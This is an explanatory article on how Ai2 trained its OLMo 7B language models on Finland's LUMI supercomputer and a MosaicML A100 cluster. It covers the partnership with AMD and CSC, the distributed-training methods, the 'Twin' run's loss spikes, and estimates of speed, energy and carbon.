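# Training OLMo on the LUMI supercomputer

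## How did OLMo come to be trained on a Finnish supercomputer?

OLMo, short for Open Language Model, is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 publishes the models with their training text, training code and copies saved during training, so that outsiders can study how such models are made. It released the first OLMo models in February 2024, after training them on two clusters of linked computers. One was LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, with GPUs made by the American chip company AMD. The other was a smaller cluster of NVIDIA GPUs provided by MosaicML, an American company that sold tools and computing for training models.

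Most laboratories outside Google trained their language models on NVIDIA hardware at the time, so it was unusual for AI2, an American non-profit, to train OLMo on AMD chips in Finland. It did so because it had almost no computing power of its own for the job, and AMD offered some.

### Pretraining, and why it takes so many GPUs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of setting those numbers. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares this prediction with the token that came next, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with more text. Turning the result into a chat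 assistant is a separate step that takes much less computation.

Each update to OLMo's weights used about 4 million tokens, according to *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), AI2's report on the project. OLMo-7B, the version behind the report's headline scores, has about 7 billion weights and was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, which works out to close to 590,000 updates.

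By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which comes to roughly 10²³ operations for OLMo-7B. Models are usually trained on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. LUMI's GPU, the AMD MI250X, peaks at 383 trillion operations per second in the number format that training mostly uses, according to LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters*. Even at that peak, which real training does not get near, a single MI250X would need about eight and a half years.

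It would also run out of memory long before that. The optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how to adjust the weights, keeps two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, 7 billion weights and their optimizer state take up about 84 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. The part of an MI250X that software treats as one GPU has 64 gigabytes. AI2 therefore used FSDP, a method in the programming framework PyTorch that splits the weights and optimizer state across all the GPUs, so that each permanently stores only a small part of the model. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their parts of it. Each GPU briefly holds the whole layer, applies it to its own share of the text, and then deletes the parts it received. At the end of the step, the GPUs combine their corrections.

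Pretraining therefore requires constant traffic between machines, and the whole group runs only as fast as its slowest machine. A warehouse of GPUs on an ordinary office network would be nearly useless for it. The machines need a fast network designed for this kind of traffic, and supercomputer centres had been building such networks for decades to run climate models and similar work.

### The machine in Kajaani

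According to a presentation by LUMI, the supercomputer's host is CSC, the Finnish IT Center for Science, a non-profit owned by the Finnish state (70%) and the country's higher education institutions (30%). LUMI has a partition of ordinary processors and a much more powerful partition of GPUs, called LUMI-G. LUMI's *GPU nodes* lists 2,978 nodes in LUMI-G (a node is one computer in the cluster), each with four MI250X GPUs, which makes 11,912 GPUs in all.

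Each MI250X in LUMI is a package of two chips, which AMD calls compute dies, each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory. Each die appears to software as a separate GPU. A node therefore has four GPUs if you count packages and eight if you count dies, and descriptions of LUMI use both numbers.

The two dies in a package can exchange up to 400 gigabytes per second. Packages in the same node can exchange up to 100 or 200, depending on the pair. For traffic to other nodes, each MI250X has its own 200-gigabit network connection, which carries up to 50 gigabytes per second counting both directions, according to LUMI's *Network and interconnect*. The switches are arranged in groups, with every switch in a group wired to every other, a layout known as a dragonfly. Giving each GPU package its own network connection is generous, and it suits FSDP, where every GPU sends data at every layer. AI2 ran on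 up to 256 nodes at once, a bit under 9% of the partition.

CSC and its partners chose LUMI's AMD chips before OLMo and for reasons unrelated to it. When LUMI published the machine's specifications, Pekka Manninen of CSC said the main reasons were technical superiority and performance per watt.

European taxpayers pay for most of LUMI. According to EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of LUMI* (2022), the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European countries buy supercomputers together, owns the system, and a consortium of ten countries led by Finland's CSC runs it. EuroHPC JU put the joint budget at €144.5 million. Before the machine was in place, CSC had given a figure of more than €202 million, half from the EU and half from the consortium countries. At its inauguration in June 2022, LUMI ranked as the fastest supercomputer in Europe and the third fastest in the world.

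The owners also split LUMI's computing time, with half going to EuroHPC, which allocates it through peer review, and half to the consortium countries in proportion to what each paid. Under the rules in LUMI's *Resource allocation*, research projects from outside Europe can use the EuroHPC half by teaming up with European groups, and every project's principal investigator must be based in the EU or an associated country. AI2, which is based in Seattle, therefore could not apply on its own. In its report, AI2 credits "a partnership with AMD and CSC" for its access. The partners' announcements don't identify the share of LUMI that AI2's hours came from or the investigator on the application. CSC seems the most likely European partner, but that is a guess.

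### A proposal to AMD

The team told the origin story itself, some years later, in an interview with Interconnects, the newsletter and podcast of Nathan Lambert, who also works on OLMo at AI2. His guests were Dirk Groeneveld, who led the pretraining, and Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini, who led the work on data. (Software produced the transcript, and Lambert warns that it often assigns lines to the wrong speaker, so it is safer to credit the account to the group.)

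In the autumn of 2022 AI2 was talking to AMD about a collaboration. The idea was to take BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers had released that year, and train it on another 300 billion tokens. AI2 sent AMD a written proposal, which "disappeared into a black hole". A month or two after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AMD came back and wanted to go ahead.

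By then more training for BLOOM "wasn't that cool anymore", and the two sides needed a project that would suit them both. On 2 February 2023, AI2 researchers held a half-day workshop to come up with one. Soldaini remembers perhaps 40 or 50 people attending, and the team now treats the date as OLMo's birthday. Management had not planned the project. Everyone involved had already committed to other work for the year, and OLMo was a side job. The only computing power they could expect to use was described in the interview as "this mysterious AMD GPUs".

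Meta's LLaMA models appeared while AI2 was still scoping the project, and the team chose to start with 7 billion parameters because that was the smallest LLaMA size. To learn what could go wrong, they read the long public logs of BLOOM and of OPT, an earlier Meta model. No open dataset was big enough, so they had to build one, Dolma. They collected the web pages around the end of March and handed over a first version of the finished dataset around the end of June. The long training runs can hardly have begun before the summer of 2023, which fits Lambert's guess that most of the pretraining happened in the second half of the year.

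AMD offered "2 million hours on Lumi", according to the interview, and Lambert immediately explains that these are GPU hours. Nobody in the conversation says whether a GPU means a whole MI250X or one of its two dies, so the amount of computing offered is uncertain by a factor of two.

LUMI's current *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as one hour on a full MI250X, and bills a job that uses a single die at half that rate. If AI2 used the same unit, its 2 million GPU-hours would equal one week on the entire GPU partition, or about 81 days on 256 nodes. If the team counted each die as a GPU, as its training code does, they would equal three and a half days on the entire partition, or around 41 days on 256 nodes. The first reading seems more likely, since a grant of time on LUMI would normally be stated in LUMI's own unit. But the 2 million figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because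 it is a round number that an engineer recalled some years later in an interview, where the speakers also misremembered a later figure by a factor of ten before someone looked it up.

As the team remembers it, CSC was still bringing LUMI online while AI2 was experimenting on it, and AI2 was in effect helping with the setup. EuroHPC JU had expected general availability by late September 2022, so either the work ran late or the GPU partition still needed work well after the official opening. AI2 was still calling the partition "new" in May 2023. The GPUs, the network and AI2's code had not been proven together, and when a run failed the team could not easily tell which of them had caused it. Groeneveld calls himself "eternally grateful" to AMD for the start and adds that the machine was "kind of difficult to run on".

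### What the partners said they wanted

AI2 announced OLMo on 11 May 2023. It planned to release the 70-billion-parameter model in early 2024 and was developing it on LUMI "in collaboration with AMD and CSC". With "very limited exceptions", AI2 promised to publish everything: the data and the code that produced it, the model, the training code, the training curves, the intermediate checkpoints and the evaluation benchmarks. It also planned to offer a public demo and to release records of conversations with users who agreed to it.

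The announced size of 70 billion parameters is ten times the size the team remembers starting from. Both accounts can be true if the team always meant the small model as a first step, though the announcement doesn't mention a smaller model.

AI2's stated aim was to build a model for researchers. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, one of the project's leads, described it as the first language model designed specifically "for scientific understanding and discovery", and Noah Smith, another lead, contrasted it with the many who were "rushing to cash in" on the technology. In a newsletter from the same month, *Our new collaborative LM initiative, toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), AI2 said its goal was to build "the best open language model in the world". According to the interview, there was also a practical motive, since the AMD hours were the only computing time available.

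AMD's statement is vaguer. Ian Ferreria, its senior director for AI solutions, spoke of the company's history of supporting science through high-performance computing and said that OLMo would let it "extend our knowledge into generative AI". AMD probably had a commercial motive too. It competes with NVIDIA in selling GPUs, and many buyers held back because they doubted that AMD's programming software, ROCm, could handle a serious training run. A well-documented model from a respected institute would be good evidence that it could. Ferreria did not give this reason, but it would explain why AMD ignored the proposal before ChatGPT came out and revived it right after. AMD had another such partner in the University of Turku, which had asked for help in moving software to LUMI. According to Aleksi Kallio of CSC in Computer Weekly, AMD, CSC and the university were working together there on large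 models for Finnish and other European languages.

Manninen, speaking for CSC, said in the announcement that open and transparent language models are "vital for the democratization of this technology" and that LUMI was well placed to become "a leading platform for natural language processing". A publicly funded centre has to show that its supercomputer is useful for more than physics and weather, and language models were the obvious way to do that in 2023.

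### MosaicML, and the release

In its May 2023 announcement, AI2 listed MosaicML and the data company Surge AI as partners "for data and training code", without mentioning any hardware from MosaicML. In their acknowledgments, Groeneveld and colleagues thank Jonathan Frankle and his MosaicML team for sharing their experience with FSDP and for "building the code base that OLMo is based on". In a copy of OLMo's model file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the header also credits MosaicML's published examples and minGPT, a small teaching program.

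MosaicML also supplied the NVIDIA cluster, which had 27 nodes with eight 40-gigabyte A100s each, or 216 GPUs in all. AI2 trained a second 7-billion-parameter model there to check that its code worked equally well on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The code that AI2 had to get running on AMD's chips in Finland descended from MosaicML's work. The software company Databricks had bought MosaicML by the time of the release, which is why some of the thanks go to Databricks.

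AI2 released OLMo 7B on 1 February 2024, meeting the "early 2024" schedule it had announced nine months before. *OLMo*, the accompanying technical post, described a first batch of four variants with 7 billion parameters, which differed in architecture, optimizer and training hardware, and one model with 1 billion. The batch did not include the 70-billion-parameter model. AI2 had trained every model in the batch on at least 2 trillion tokens, and it released the data, code and checkpoints under licences that let others reuse the work. It had used both LUMI and the Mosaic platform for training. LUMI called its machine "critical" to the pretraining, and Frankle, by then at Databricks, was "especially proud" that the model had been developed on the Mosaic platform.

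## Did AMD and NVIDIA hardware produce the same model?

AI2 trained the same 7-billion-parameter design on each cluster to check that the code ran on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs "without any loss in performance". Groeneveld and colleagues found that the two models had "nearly identical performance" on their evaluation suite by 2 trillion tokens. This result compares the models' test scores, not the speed of the machines.

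The two runs ended with different weights, as any two such runs would. AI2 claims the models were about equally good. That is probably true, but the evidence is limited because AI2 did only one run per machine and its report doesn't show the two models' scores side by side.

### How the same code ran on both

At its full 256 nodes, the LUMI run had 1,024 MI250X GPUs, or 2,048 compute dies, compared with 216 A100s at MosaicML. A single node looked much the same to software on both clusters, with eight devices (A100s or dies) and 800 gigabits per second of network capacity. AI2's command for starting a training run launches eight copies of the program per node, one per device, which suits either machine. AMD's *Pretraining an OLMo model with PyTorch FSDP*, a tutorial for AMD GPUs, uses the same script from AI2's repository to start training a later 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

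AI2 wrote that script in PyTorch. When a researcher writes an instruction such as "multiply these two matrices", PyTorch calls a routine that suits the hardware, from CUDA on an NVIDIA GPU or from ROCm on an AMD one. PyTorch has officially supported ROCm since version 1.8, and according to LUMI, standard PyTorch programs usually run on it without changes. The difficulties come from custom routines written directly in CUDA for speed, and AMD has a tool called HIPIFY for converting them.

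FSDP is part of PyTorch, so it also works on both makes of GPU, and it works with very different numbers of them. The 84 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state come to about 0.4 gigabytes per GPU on 216 A100s and about 0.04 gigabytes per die on 2,048 dies. Both leave nearly all of the memory free for the layer in use and for intermediate results.

Both chips can calculate in bfloat16, a format that stores a number in 16 bits instead of 32. It covers about the same range of sizes as the 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits. Calculating in bfloat16 is much faster and is precise enough for most of the multiplications inside the model, but not for adding up long lists of numbers. For example, 256 + 1 comes out as 256 because bfloat16 can't represent 257.

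This matters at the end of every step, when the GPUs add up their corrections, or gradients. With hundreds or thousands of GPUs contributing, small corrections could vanish from the total, and the loss could depend on how many GPUs took part. AI2 therefore had the GPUs add gradients in full 32-bit precision, and it kept the stored weights and optimizer state in 32 bits as well. (The cheaper method doesn't always fail. Groeneveld and colleagues list Falcon-7B, a comparable model, as having added its gradients in bfloat16.)

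To exchange this data between GPUs, PyTorch uses the NCCL library on NVIDIA hardware and AMD's equivalent, RCCL, on AMD hardware. According to TUNI ITC's guide for LUMI users, RCCL needs an extra plugin for fast traffic between nodes on LUMI's Slingshot-11 network. Without it, FSDP would be very slow. The plugin is part of the software environment around the training program, so the model code can stay the same.

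Portable code still takes work to set up. In the interview with Interconnects, the team estimated that an experienced person might need a week on a new cluster just to get the drivers and environment variables right. Databricks also reports training language models on AMD hardware, using 128 MI250s, which are close relatives of LUMI's GPU.

### Which model came from which machine

OLMo-7B, the model behind the report's headline scores, was trained on the NVIDIA cluster. The model trained on LUMI was OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, or "the Twin". The report's table of energy use labels both runs "OLMo-7B", but AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B* lists the Twin under MI250X GPUs at LUMI and OLMo 7B under A100s from MosaicML.

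The file paths in the Twin's training log point to LUMI, and the folder for saved checkpoints is called "mitchish-lumi". However, the log's page on the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases, AI2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), has the tag "mosaicml-7b-v1", which could suggest that the Twin was trained on the MosaicML cluster instead. The tag may be left over from a configuration that AI2 first wrote for that cluster, but that is a guess. The hardware details on the page don't show where the Twin was trained, because they describe the computer that uploaded the log in February 2024, after training had finished.

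The batch sizes provide an independent check. For the 7-billion-parameter design, the report gives 2,048 sequences per update in the main text and 2,160 in an appendix, without linking either figure to a machine. Each sequence is 2,048 tokens long.

The Twin's log ends at 1,912,841,699,328 tokens. That is exactly 456,057 updates of 2,048 sequences, while a batch of 2,160 would not give a whole number. (The total is about 4% short of the 2 trillion tokens that AI2 had set as the run's length. AI2 put the published log together from 24 pieces, and the very end may be missing.)

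Checkpoint names indicate that OLMo-7B was trained with 2,160 sequences per update, not 2,048. AI2 labels one checkpoint as step 452,000 and 2,000 billion tokens. That many updates would make 1,999.5 billion tokens with 2,160 sequences per update, but only 1,896 billion with 2,048.

Each batch size also divides evenly among its own machine's processors. A batch of 2,160 gives each of the 216 A100s ten sequences, whereas 2,048 could not be split equally among them. On 256 LUMI nodes, a batch of 2,048 gives each die one sequence. Because AI2 used a larger batch on the A100s, OLMo-7B reached 2.46 trillion tokens in about 556,000 updates instead of the roughly 590,000 needed with batches of 2,048.

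| | OLMo-7B | The Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | MosaicML, 27 nodes | LUMI, up to 256 nodes |
| GPUs | 216 A100s | up to 1,024 MI250Xs (2,048 dies) |
| Sequences per update | 2,160 | 2,048 |
| Tokens per update | 4,423,680 | 4,194,304 |
| Length of training | 2.46 trillion tokens | about 2 trillion tokens |
| Recurring loss spikes | no | yes |

The weights released as OLMo-7B were trained on NVIDIA GPUs, which according to Groeneveld and colleagues were in Australia. When AI2 released the model, LUMI announced it as "developed with LUMI", which is a fair description of the project, but not of where these weights were trained.

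### How good is the evidence that the models were equivalent?

The report does not quantify "nearly identical". Its core tests are eight sets of questions, mostly on common sense and school science, which are a coarse way to check for small differences between models. OLMo-7B averages 69.3% on them, compared with 69.6% for Meta's LLaMA 7B, 69.8% for MosaicML's MPT-7B, 70.3% for Falcon-7B and 70.5% for Llama 2 7B. All five are within 1.2 points of each other, even though several organizations trained them on different data. Two models with the same design and the same data could easily match on such tests and still differ in ways that the tests miss.

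A serious fault on one of the machines would probably have shown up in the scores. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with far less training, averages 63.0%. The result is therefore decent evidence that nothing went badly wrong on LUMI, but weak evidence about subtler problems.

The two models may also have been compared at different learning rates. The learning rate is the size of the adjustment that the optimizer makes at each update. AI2 lowered it steadily during training to a tenth of its peak, and models tend to score better as it falls. The model card points to OLMo-7B's checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, which is the natural one to compare with the Twin. If AI2 planned OLMo-7B's schedule to end at 2.46 trillion tokens, the learning rate at that checkpoint was still about 27% of its peak. The Twin's schedule was planned to end at 2 trillion, so its learning rate would have been down to 10%.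 That would give the Twin a small advantage, so it could be slightly weaker than OLMo-7B even if their scores were equal.

A more sensitive comparison would use the training loss, which measures prediction error. The Twin's log ends with the values 2.0855 and 8.049. These are almost certainly the model's final training loss and perplexity, since perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and the two values fit that relation. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. AI2 released the same measurements for OLMo-7B. Both models trained on the same text in the same order during their first pass through the data, so one could average each model's loss over the same long stretch of text and compare the results. The difficulty of the text would then affect both averages equally, though the learning rates might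 still differ.

Even then, there would be only one run per machine. Two runs on the same cluster also end up somewhat different if they start from different random weights. Without knowing how different, nobody can tell whether a small gap between the Twin and OLMo-7B comes from the hardware. The four 7-billion-parameter variants AI2 announced seem to come from only these two runs, since the four versions on the model card are the Twin and three snapshots of OLMo-7B.

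### The Twin's loss spikes

The two runs differed visibly in one respect. AI2 writes in a note on *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a page of training curves, that the Twin had a series of "fast spikes", sudden jumps in the loss that soon went away, "unlike the other OLMo-7B run". AI2 kept the run going because it recovered every time, and later came to believe the cause was "a bad random initialization of the model weights".

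Initialization sets the weights' values before training starts. The program draws them at random according to a recipe, which determines, for example, how large they tend to be. In the later Interconnects interview, the team blamed the recipe, which Groeneveld now calls "too clever", although the note by itself could also mean that the recipe was fine and the Twin got an unlucky draw. AI2 took the recipe from another open project, OpenLM, because it did better in trials of 100 or 200 billion tokens. The trouble appeared only in much longer runs.

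The team worked this out in 2024, after a much larger model had failed. That model had fast spikes that became more frequent during training, and its gradients slowly grew. Both problems also appeared at 7 billion parameters, where experiments took less compute. The team compared its setup with that of Amber, an open model from the LLM360 project that had neither problem, and changed its own setup one or two features at a time until training was smooth. Each trial took about 12 hours. The new method for setting the starting weights was the biggest change between OLMo 1 and OLMo 2.

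This makes the recipe a likely part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because OLMo-7B presumably started from the same recipe and didn't have the Twin's spikes. The difference may also come from the AMD hardware and its software, or from chance. AI2 doesn't discuss the hardware in its note, although LUMI's GPU partition was still new.

AI2 could test the two main possible causes of the spikes, the initialization and the hardware or ROCm, by swapping the starting weights. It would train from the Twin's starting weights on A100s and from OLMo-7B's on LUMI, with the same batches in both runs. Spikes in the A100 run would suggest that the initialization caused them. If they appeared in the LUMI run instead, the hardware or ROCm would be the cause. Both runs would have to be long because the spikes became more common late in training.

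A smaller test would start from a checkpoint of the Twin just before a spike and replay the same batches several times on each machine. AI2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, so a replay would take about 0.2% of the full run's computing. Spikes on both machines would show that they can occur without a momentary fault on LUMI. Small errors on LUMI could still have left the weights prone to spikes much earlier, and only the full swap could test that. AI2 describes neither experiment in its accounts of the spikes, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

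### What can other people reproduce?

"Reproducible" can mean that repeating the training gives exactly the same numbers. That isn't possible across these two kinds of hardware, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. The 32-bit format has the same problem, but with far smaller errors. A cluster of 216 GPUs adds up gradients in a different order from one of 2,048, and AMD's and NVIDIA's libraries divide up their multiplications differently. Each update builds on the last, so tiny differences grow over hundreds of thousands of updates. Here, the different batch sizes alone ruled out identical weights.

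The release makes it unusually easy to train on the same data in the same order. AI2 shuffled the data identically for each run. It published a file with the order of OLMo-7B's first pass through the data and a tool for looking up the exact tokens in any batch, so a researcher can find out what the model was training on when something odd happened. The two models have to be compared by tokens rather than updates, because after 100,000 updates OLMo-7B had trained on 442 billion tokens and the Twin on 419 billion. The order changes after the first pass because AI2 reshuffled the data before OLMo-7B started on it again.

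According to the model card, AI2 lost some checkpoints "due to an error". The card also gives two values for beta2, the optimizer setting that controls how many recent updates are used to estimate the usual size of a gradient. One table lists 0.99, or roughly the last 100 updates, and another lists 0.95, or roughly the last 20. The report has 0.95. For anyone repeating the run, AI2's configuration files are a better source for the settings than the tables.

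In the loosest sense, a new run produces the same model if it ends with similar scores. AI2 claims this for its two clusters. Outsiders can check the claim without training anything, because AI2 has published its evaluation code and the Twin's full weights, a 27.6-gigabyte file in the *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* repository on Hugging Face. Training a new model is harder, and people who try tend to change things. Hall, in *Olmo 7B Replication*, used AI2's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and version 1.7 of its data, but replaced the method that keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range. A run with a change like that can produce similar results at best.

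To find out how similar two good runs normally are, researchers have to repeat the training with only the random choices changed. AI2 later did this on a smaller scale with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, running the short final stage of pretraining three times on 50 billion tokens each, with the data in a different order each time. Doing the same for the full 2 trillion tokens on both LUMI and the A100s would have taken six complete runs instead of two.

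## How fast was training on LUMI, and what did it cost?

AI2's report gives no tokens-per-second figure for training OLMo on either LUMI or the A100s. AI2 says it generally chose the model's settings to train as fast as possible on its hardware without making training unstable. For example, it padded the vocabulary from 50,280 entries to 50,304, a multiple of 128, to gain speed.

Training speed on LUMI can still be estimated from a remark in an interview, an unlabelled number in the Twin's log and the energy figures. These suggest about 700 tokens per second for each compute die, or roughly 15% of its peak speed, and a run of about a month.

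### The 35-day run

In the interview with Interconnects, Groeneveld recalled that AI2's first complete run of the 7-billion-parameter model took 35 days, and that AI2 could now train the same model in three. He didn't say which cluster the first run was on. If that run covered 2 trillion tokens, the cluster averaged about 661,000 tokens per second.

The speed of each GPU depends on how many shared the work, and the table below gives three possibilities. Its last column is the FLOPS utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that training uses. At six operations per weight, OLMo needs about 42 billion operations per token. A compute die peaks at 192 trillion operations per second, according to Kallio's 2024 CSC presentation, *How LLM models are trained on LUMI*. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion, according to Venigalla's MosaicML blog post, *Training LLMs at Scale with AMD MI250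 GPUs*.

| If the 35-day run used | Tokens per second, each | FLOPS utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 dies (128 LUMI nodes) | 646 | 14% |
| 2,048 dies (256 LUMI nodes) | 323 | 7% |
| 216 A100s | 3,060 | 41% |

A utilization of 7% would be very low even for a new machine, but the other two figures are believable. If Groeneveld meant OLMo-7B's full 2.46 trillion tokens, each A100 would have processed about 3,770 tokens per second, or 51% of its peak, which is high but possible. The 35-day figure alone doesn't show which cluster he meant.

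### The number in the Twin's log

The Twin most likely trained at 695.6 tokens per second per die. That number appears without a label in the summary of its training log, just before the token total, the loss and the perplexity.

On its page of charts for the run, AI2 labels the token total "throughput/total_tokens", so the number next to it could well be another throughput measurement. A later log, AI2's *OLMo-1.7-7B-anneal* (2024), has 7,574.6 in the same position. That is close to the 7,000 tokens per second per GPU that Groeneveld gives for later 7-billion-parameter training, after AI2 had moved to NVIDIA's newer H100s. The program that AI2 later wrote to replace OLMo's original training code also measures speed in "tokens per second per device", according to AI2's *Source code for olmo_core.train.common*, and on LUMI a device is one die.

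If that reading is right, each die performed about 29 trillion operations per second (695.6 times 42 billion), or 15% of its peak. The six-operations rule leaves out part of the attention calculation, in which the model relates tokens to one another. Including it raises utilization to about 16%. The summary probably keeps only the last speed recorded, so the average over the whole run may differ.

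Judging by the log, AI2 may have trained the Twin on 1,024 dies, half of its maximum on LUMI. Each GPU processed 4,096 tokens at a time, or two sequences, according to AI2. The Twin's unlabelled settings include the values 2, 2, 1, 2 in a row, which would fit two sequences per die in each update, processed in a single pass. (The later log has 2, 16, 8, 2 in the same place, which would fit 16 sequences per GPU in eight passes of two.) At two sequences per die, the Twin's batch of 2,048 sequences would occupy 1,024 dies.

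A run on 1,024 dies, each processing 695.6 tokens per second, would get through 2 trillion tokens in 32.5 days. Groeneveld's figure of 35 days leaves two and a half days for interruptions. With 2,048 dies at the same speed per die, the run would have taken about 16 days.

Either way, the run would have used about 800,000 die-hours, or 400,000 hours on whole MI250X GPUs. AMD offered 2 million hours, so the run would have used 20% of them if an hour meant a whole GPU, or 40% if it meant a die.

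The later improvement to three days came mostly from better chips. An H100 processed 7,000 tokens per second, ten times as many as a LUMI die at 695.6. Its peak speed is only about five times as high, so the other factor of two came from running closer to that peak, at around 30% of it. At 7,000 tokens per second per chip, training on 2 trillion tokens in three days would take about 1,100 H100s.

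### Could LUMI have gone faster?

Benchmarks suggest that LUMI's GPUs could reach considerably more than 15% utilization. In a later test published by LUMI, Väinö Hatanpää of CSC measured the training speed of a model with 140 billion parameters. On 48 nodes, each MI250X reached 161.2 trillion operations per second out of a possible 383 trillion, or 42% utilization. On 768 nodes, with the same batch size, each GPU ran at 80% of that speed, so 16 times as many GPUs trained the model almost 13 times as fast.

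Hatanpää blames most of the loss on putting different layers of the model on different GPUs, which made some GPUs wait for others to finish. When he increased the batch size along with the number of nodes, the speed per GPU barely fell, which suggests that LUMI's network was not the problem.

He had planned to use the entire machine, but a bug in PyTorch kept jobs with more than about 4,000 processes (one per die) from starting reliably. The 768-node job, with 6,144 processes, was the largest he could start reliably. AI2's largest jobs on LUMI had 2,048 processes, so this bug probably didn't affect them.

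In 2023, MosaicML tested the MI250, a slightly slower version of LUMI's GPU. Its June tests used a single node with four MI250s. Venigalla reported in *Training LLMs with AMD MI250 GPUs and MosaicML* that each MI250 trained models about 80% as fast as a 40-gigabyte A100 and 73% as fast as an 80-gigabyte one. By October, newer AMD software had raised those figures to 85% and 77%. MosaicML also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 128 MI250s. The speed per GPU fell only from 166 trillion operations per second on four GPUs to 159 trillion, or 44% of peak, on 128.

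MosaicML had a commercial interest in a good result for AMD. NVIDIA GPUs were scarce at the time, and Venigalla writes that competition between chip makers would lower prices for MosaicML's customers. MosaicML also had early access to AMD's 128-GPU cluster. But the tests use public training code, and they show that AMD's chip was slower than NVIDIA's.

In these tests, a whole MI250 was at least two and a half times as fast as the two dies of an MI250X in the Twin's run. But none of the benchmarks reproduces AI2's training run. CSC's model was 20 times as large and used different training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed. CSC also turned on a speed feature that it advised others not to use, because the feature conflicted with other settings in real training.

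MosaicML's largest test is a closer comparison, since it used FSDP and a model of the same size. However, each die processed six sequences per update, compared with probably two for the Twin. With FSDP, a GPU that processes more text each time it collects a layer's weights spends a larger share of its time calculating rather than exchanging data. MosaicML also used a much smaller cluster and probably newer software than AI2 had when it started. These differences explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that AI2 could probably have trained faster on LUMI with more tuning.

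MosaicML also tested whether training goes the same way on both makes of chip. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model from the same starting weights on A100s and on MI250s, and the loss curves were almost identical. They stayed that way when it switched the run between the two every 200 updates. This is a cleaner comparison than AI2's, but it covered only 1 billion tokens, which may be too few for problems like the Twin's loss spikes to appear.

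### A new cluster and a new vendor

Groeneveld was grateful to AMD but found LUMI hard to run on, for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. In the same interview, the team said that new hardware tends to fail for about the first three months, for reasons unrelated to the model. On an established cluster with new GPUs, engineers can at least assume that the network works, but LUMI was also a new cluster, and AMD was a fairly new supplier for this kind of work.

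The published log is in 24 pieces, which suggests that AI2 restarted the Twin about 23 times, or once every day and a half in a 35-day run. A restart doesn't necessarily mean that something broke, since shared supercomputers usually limit how long a job can run. But each unplanned stop could erase up to an hour and a half of work on all 1,024 dies, because the 1,000 updates between checkpoints would take about that long at the estimated speed.

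AI2 could have told other LUMI users more about its failed training runs. It says in its report that it didn't have space to document runs that diverged or failed to learn. The log covers only the Twin, so the number of failed attempts before it is unknown.

*FinGPT* (2023) trained a set of Finnish language models on up to 192 LUMI nodes, using a framework whose custom CUDA routines had to be adapted for AMD's chips. AI2 avoided much of that work by building on standard PyTorch.

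### Energy

AI2 estimated that training the Twin on LUMI took 135 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and training OLMo-7B on the A100s took 104 MWh. It measured the power draw of one node every 25 milliseconds, averaged it over the run and multiplied the average by the number of nodes.

These figures help identify which run took 35 days. The A100 run used 104 MWh on 216 GPUs, which over 35 days would be an average of 573 watts per GPU. An A100 draws at most 400 watts, so the run must have taken at least 50 days. On LUMI, 35 days would mean an average of 157 watts per die with 1,024 dies, or 78 watts with 2,048. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) assumed an average of 200 watts per die for later work on MI250Xs. The most likely explanation is that Groeneveld was remembering the Twin's run, which used 1,024 dies.

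AI2's table labels the figures as GPU power, but the text describes measuring a whole node. If the A100 figure included processors, memory and fans, each eight-GPU node would have averaged 4.6 kilowatts. That is within the 6.5-kilowatt maximum MosaicML lists for such a node, so a 35-day run on the A100s would be possible after all.

LUMI used more energy per token than the A100 cluster, but the size of the gap is uncertain because AI2 doesn't say how many tokens the A100 cluster's 104 MWh covers. If the Twin trained on 2 trillion tokens, it used about 68 kilowatt-hours per billion tokens on LUMI. OLMo-7B used 52 on the A100 cluster if the 104 MWh covers only its first 2 trillion tokens, which makes LUMI's figure about 30% higher. If the 104 MWh covers all 2.46 trillion, OLMo-7B used 42 and LUMI's figure is about 60% higher.

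The chip probably explains only part of this. MosaicML found that an MI250 was 85% as fast as a 40-gigabyte A100, and by its figures, maximum node power per GPU is slightly lower for AMD. On those numbers, the AMD system would need only about 9% more energy per token. Low utilization is a likely reason for the rest, since GPUs still draw power while they wait for data.

### Carbon

AI2 reports no carbon emissions for LUMI and about 70 tonnes of CO2 for the A100s, even though the LUMI run used more electricity. LUMI runs on hydropower, which AI2 counts as carbon-free. The A100s were in Australia, so AI2 used the national average of 0.610 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

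AI2 increases its energy figure by 10% to cover cooling and other data-centre overhead before it calculates emissions. Its headline total of 239 MWh is the sum of 135 and 104 MWh and excludes this overhead, although its description of the method implies that the overhead is included. Adding it brings the total to about 263 MWh.

| | The Twin (LUMI) | OLMo-7B (A100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in AI2's table | 135 MWh | 104 MWh |
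| Energy with 10% overhead | 149 MWh | 114 MWh |
| CO2 as AI2 reports it | 0 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
| CO2 at 0.024 kg per kWh (hydropower) | about 3.5 tonnes | about 2.7 tonnes |
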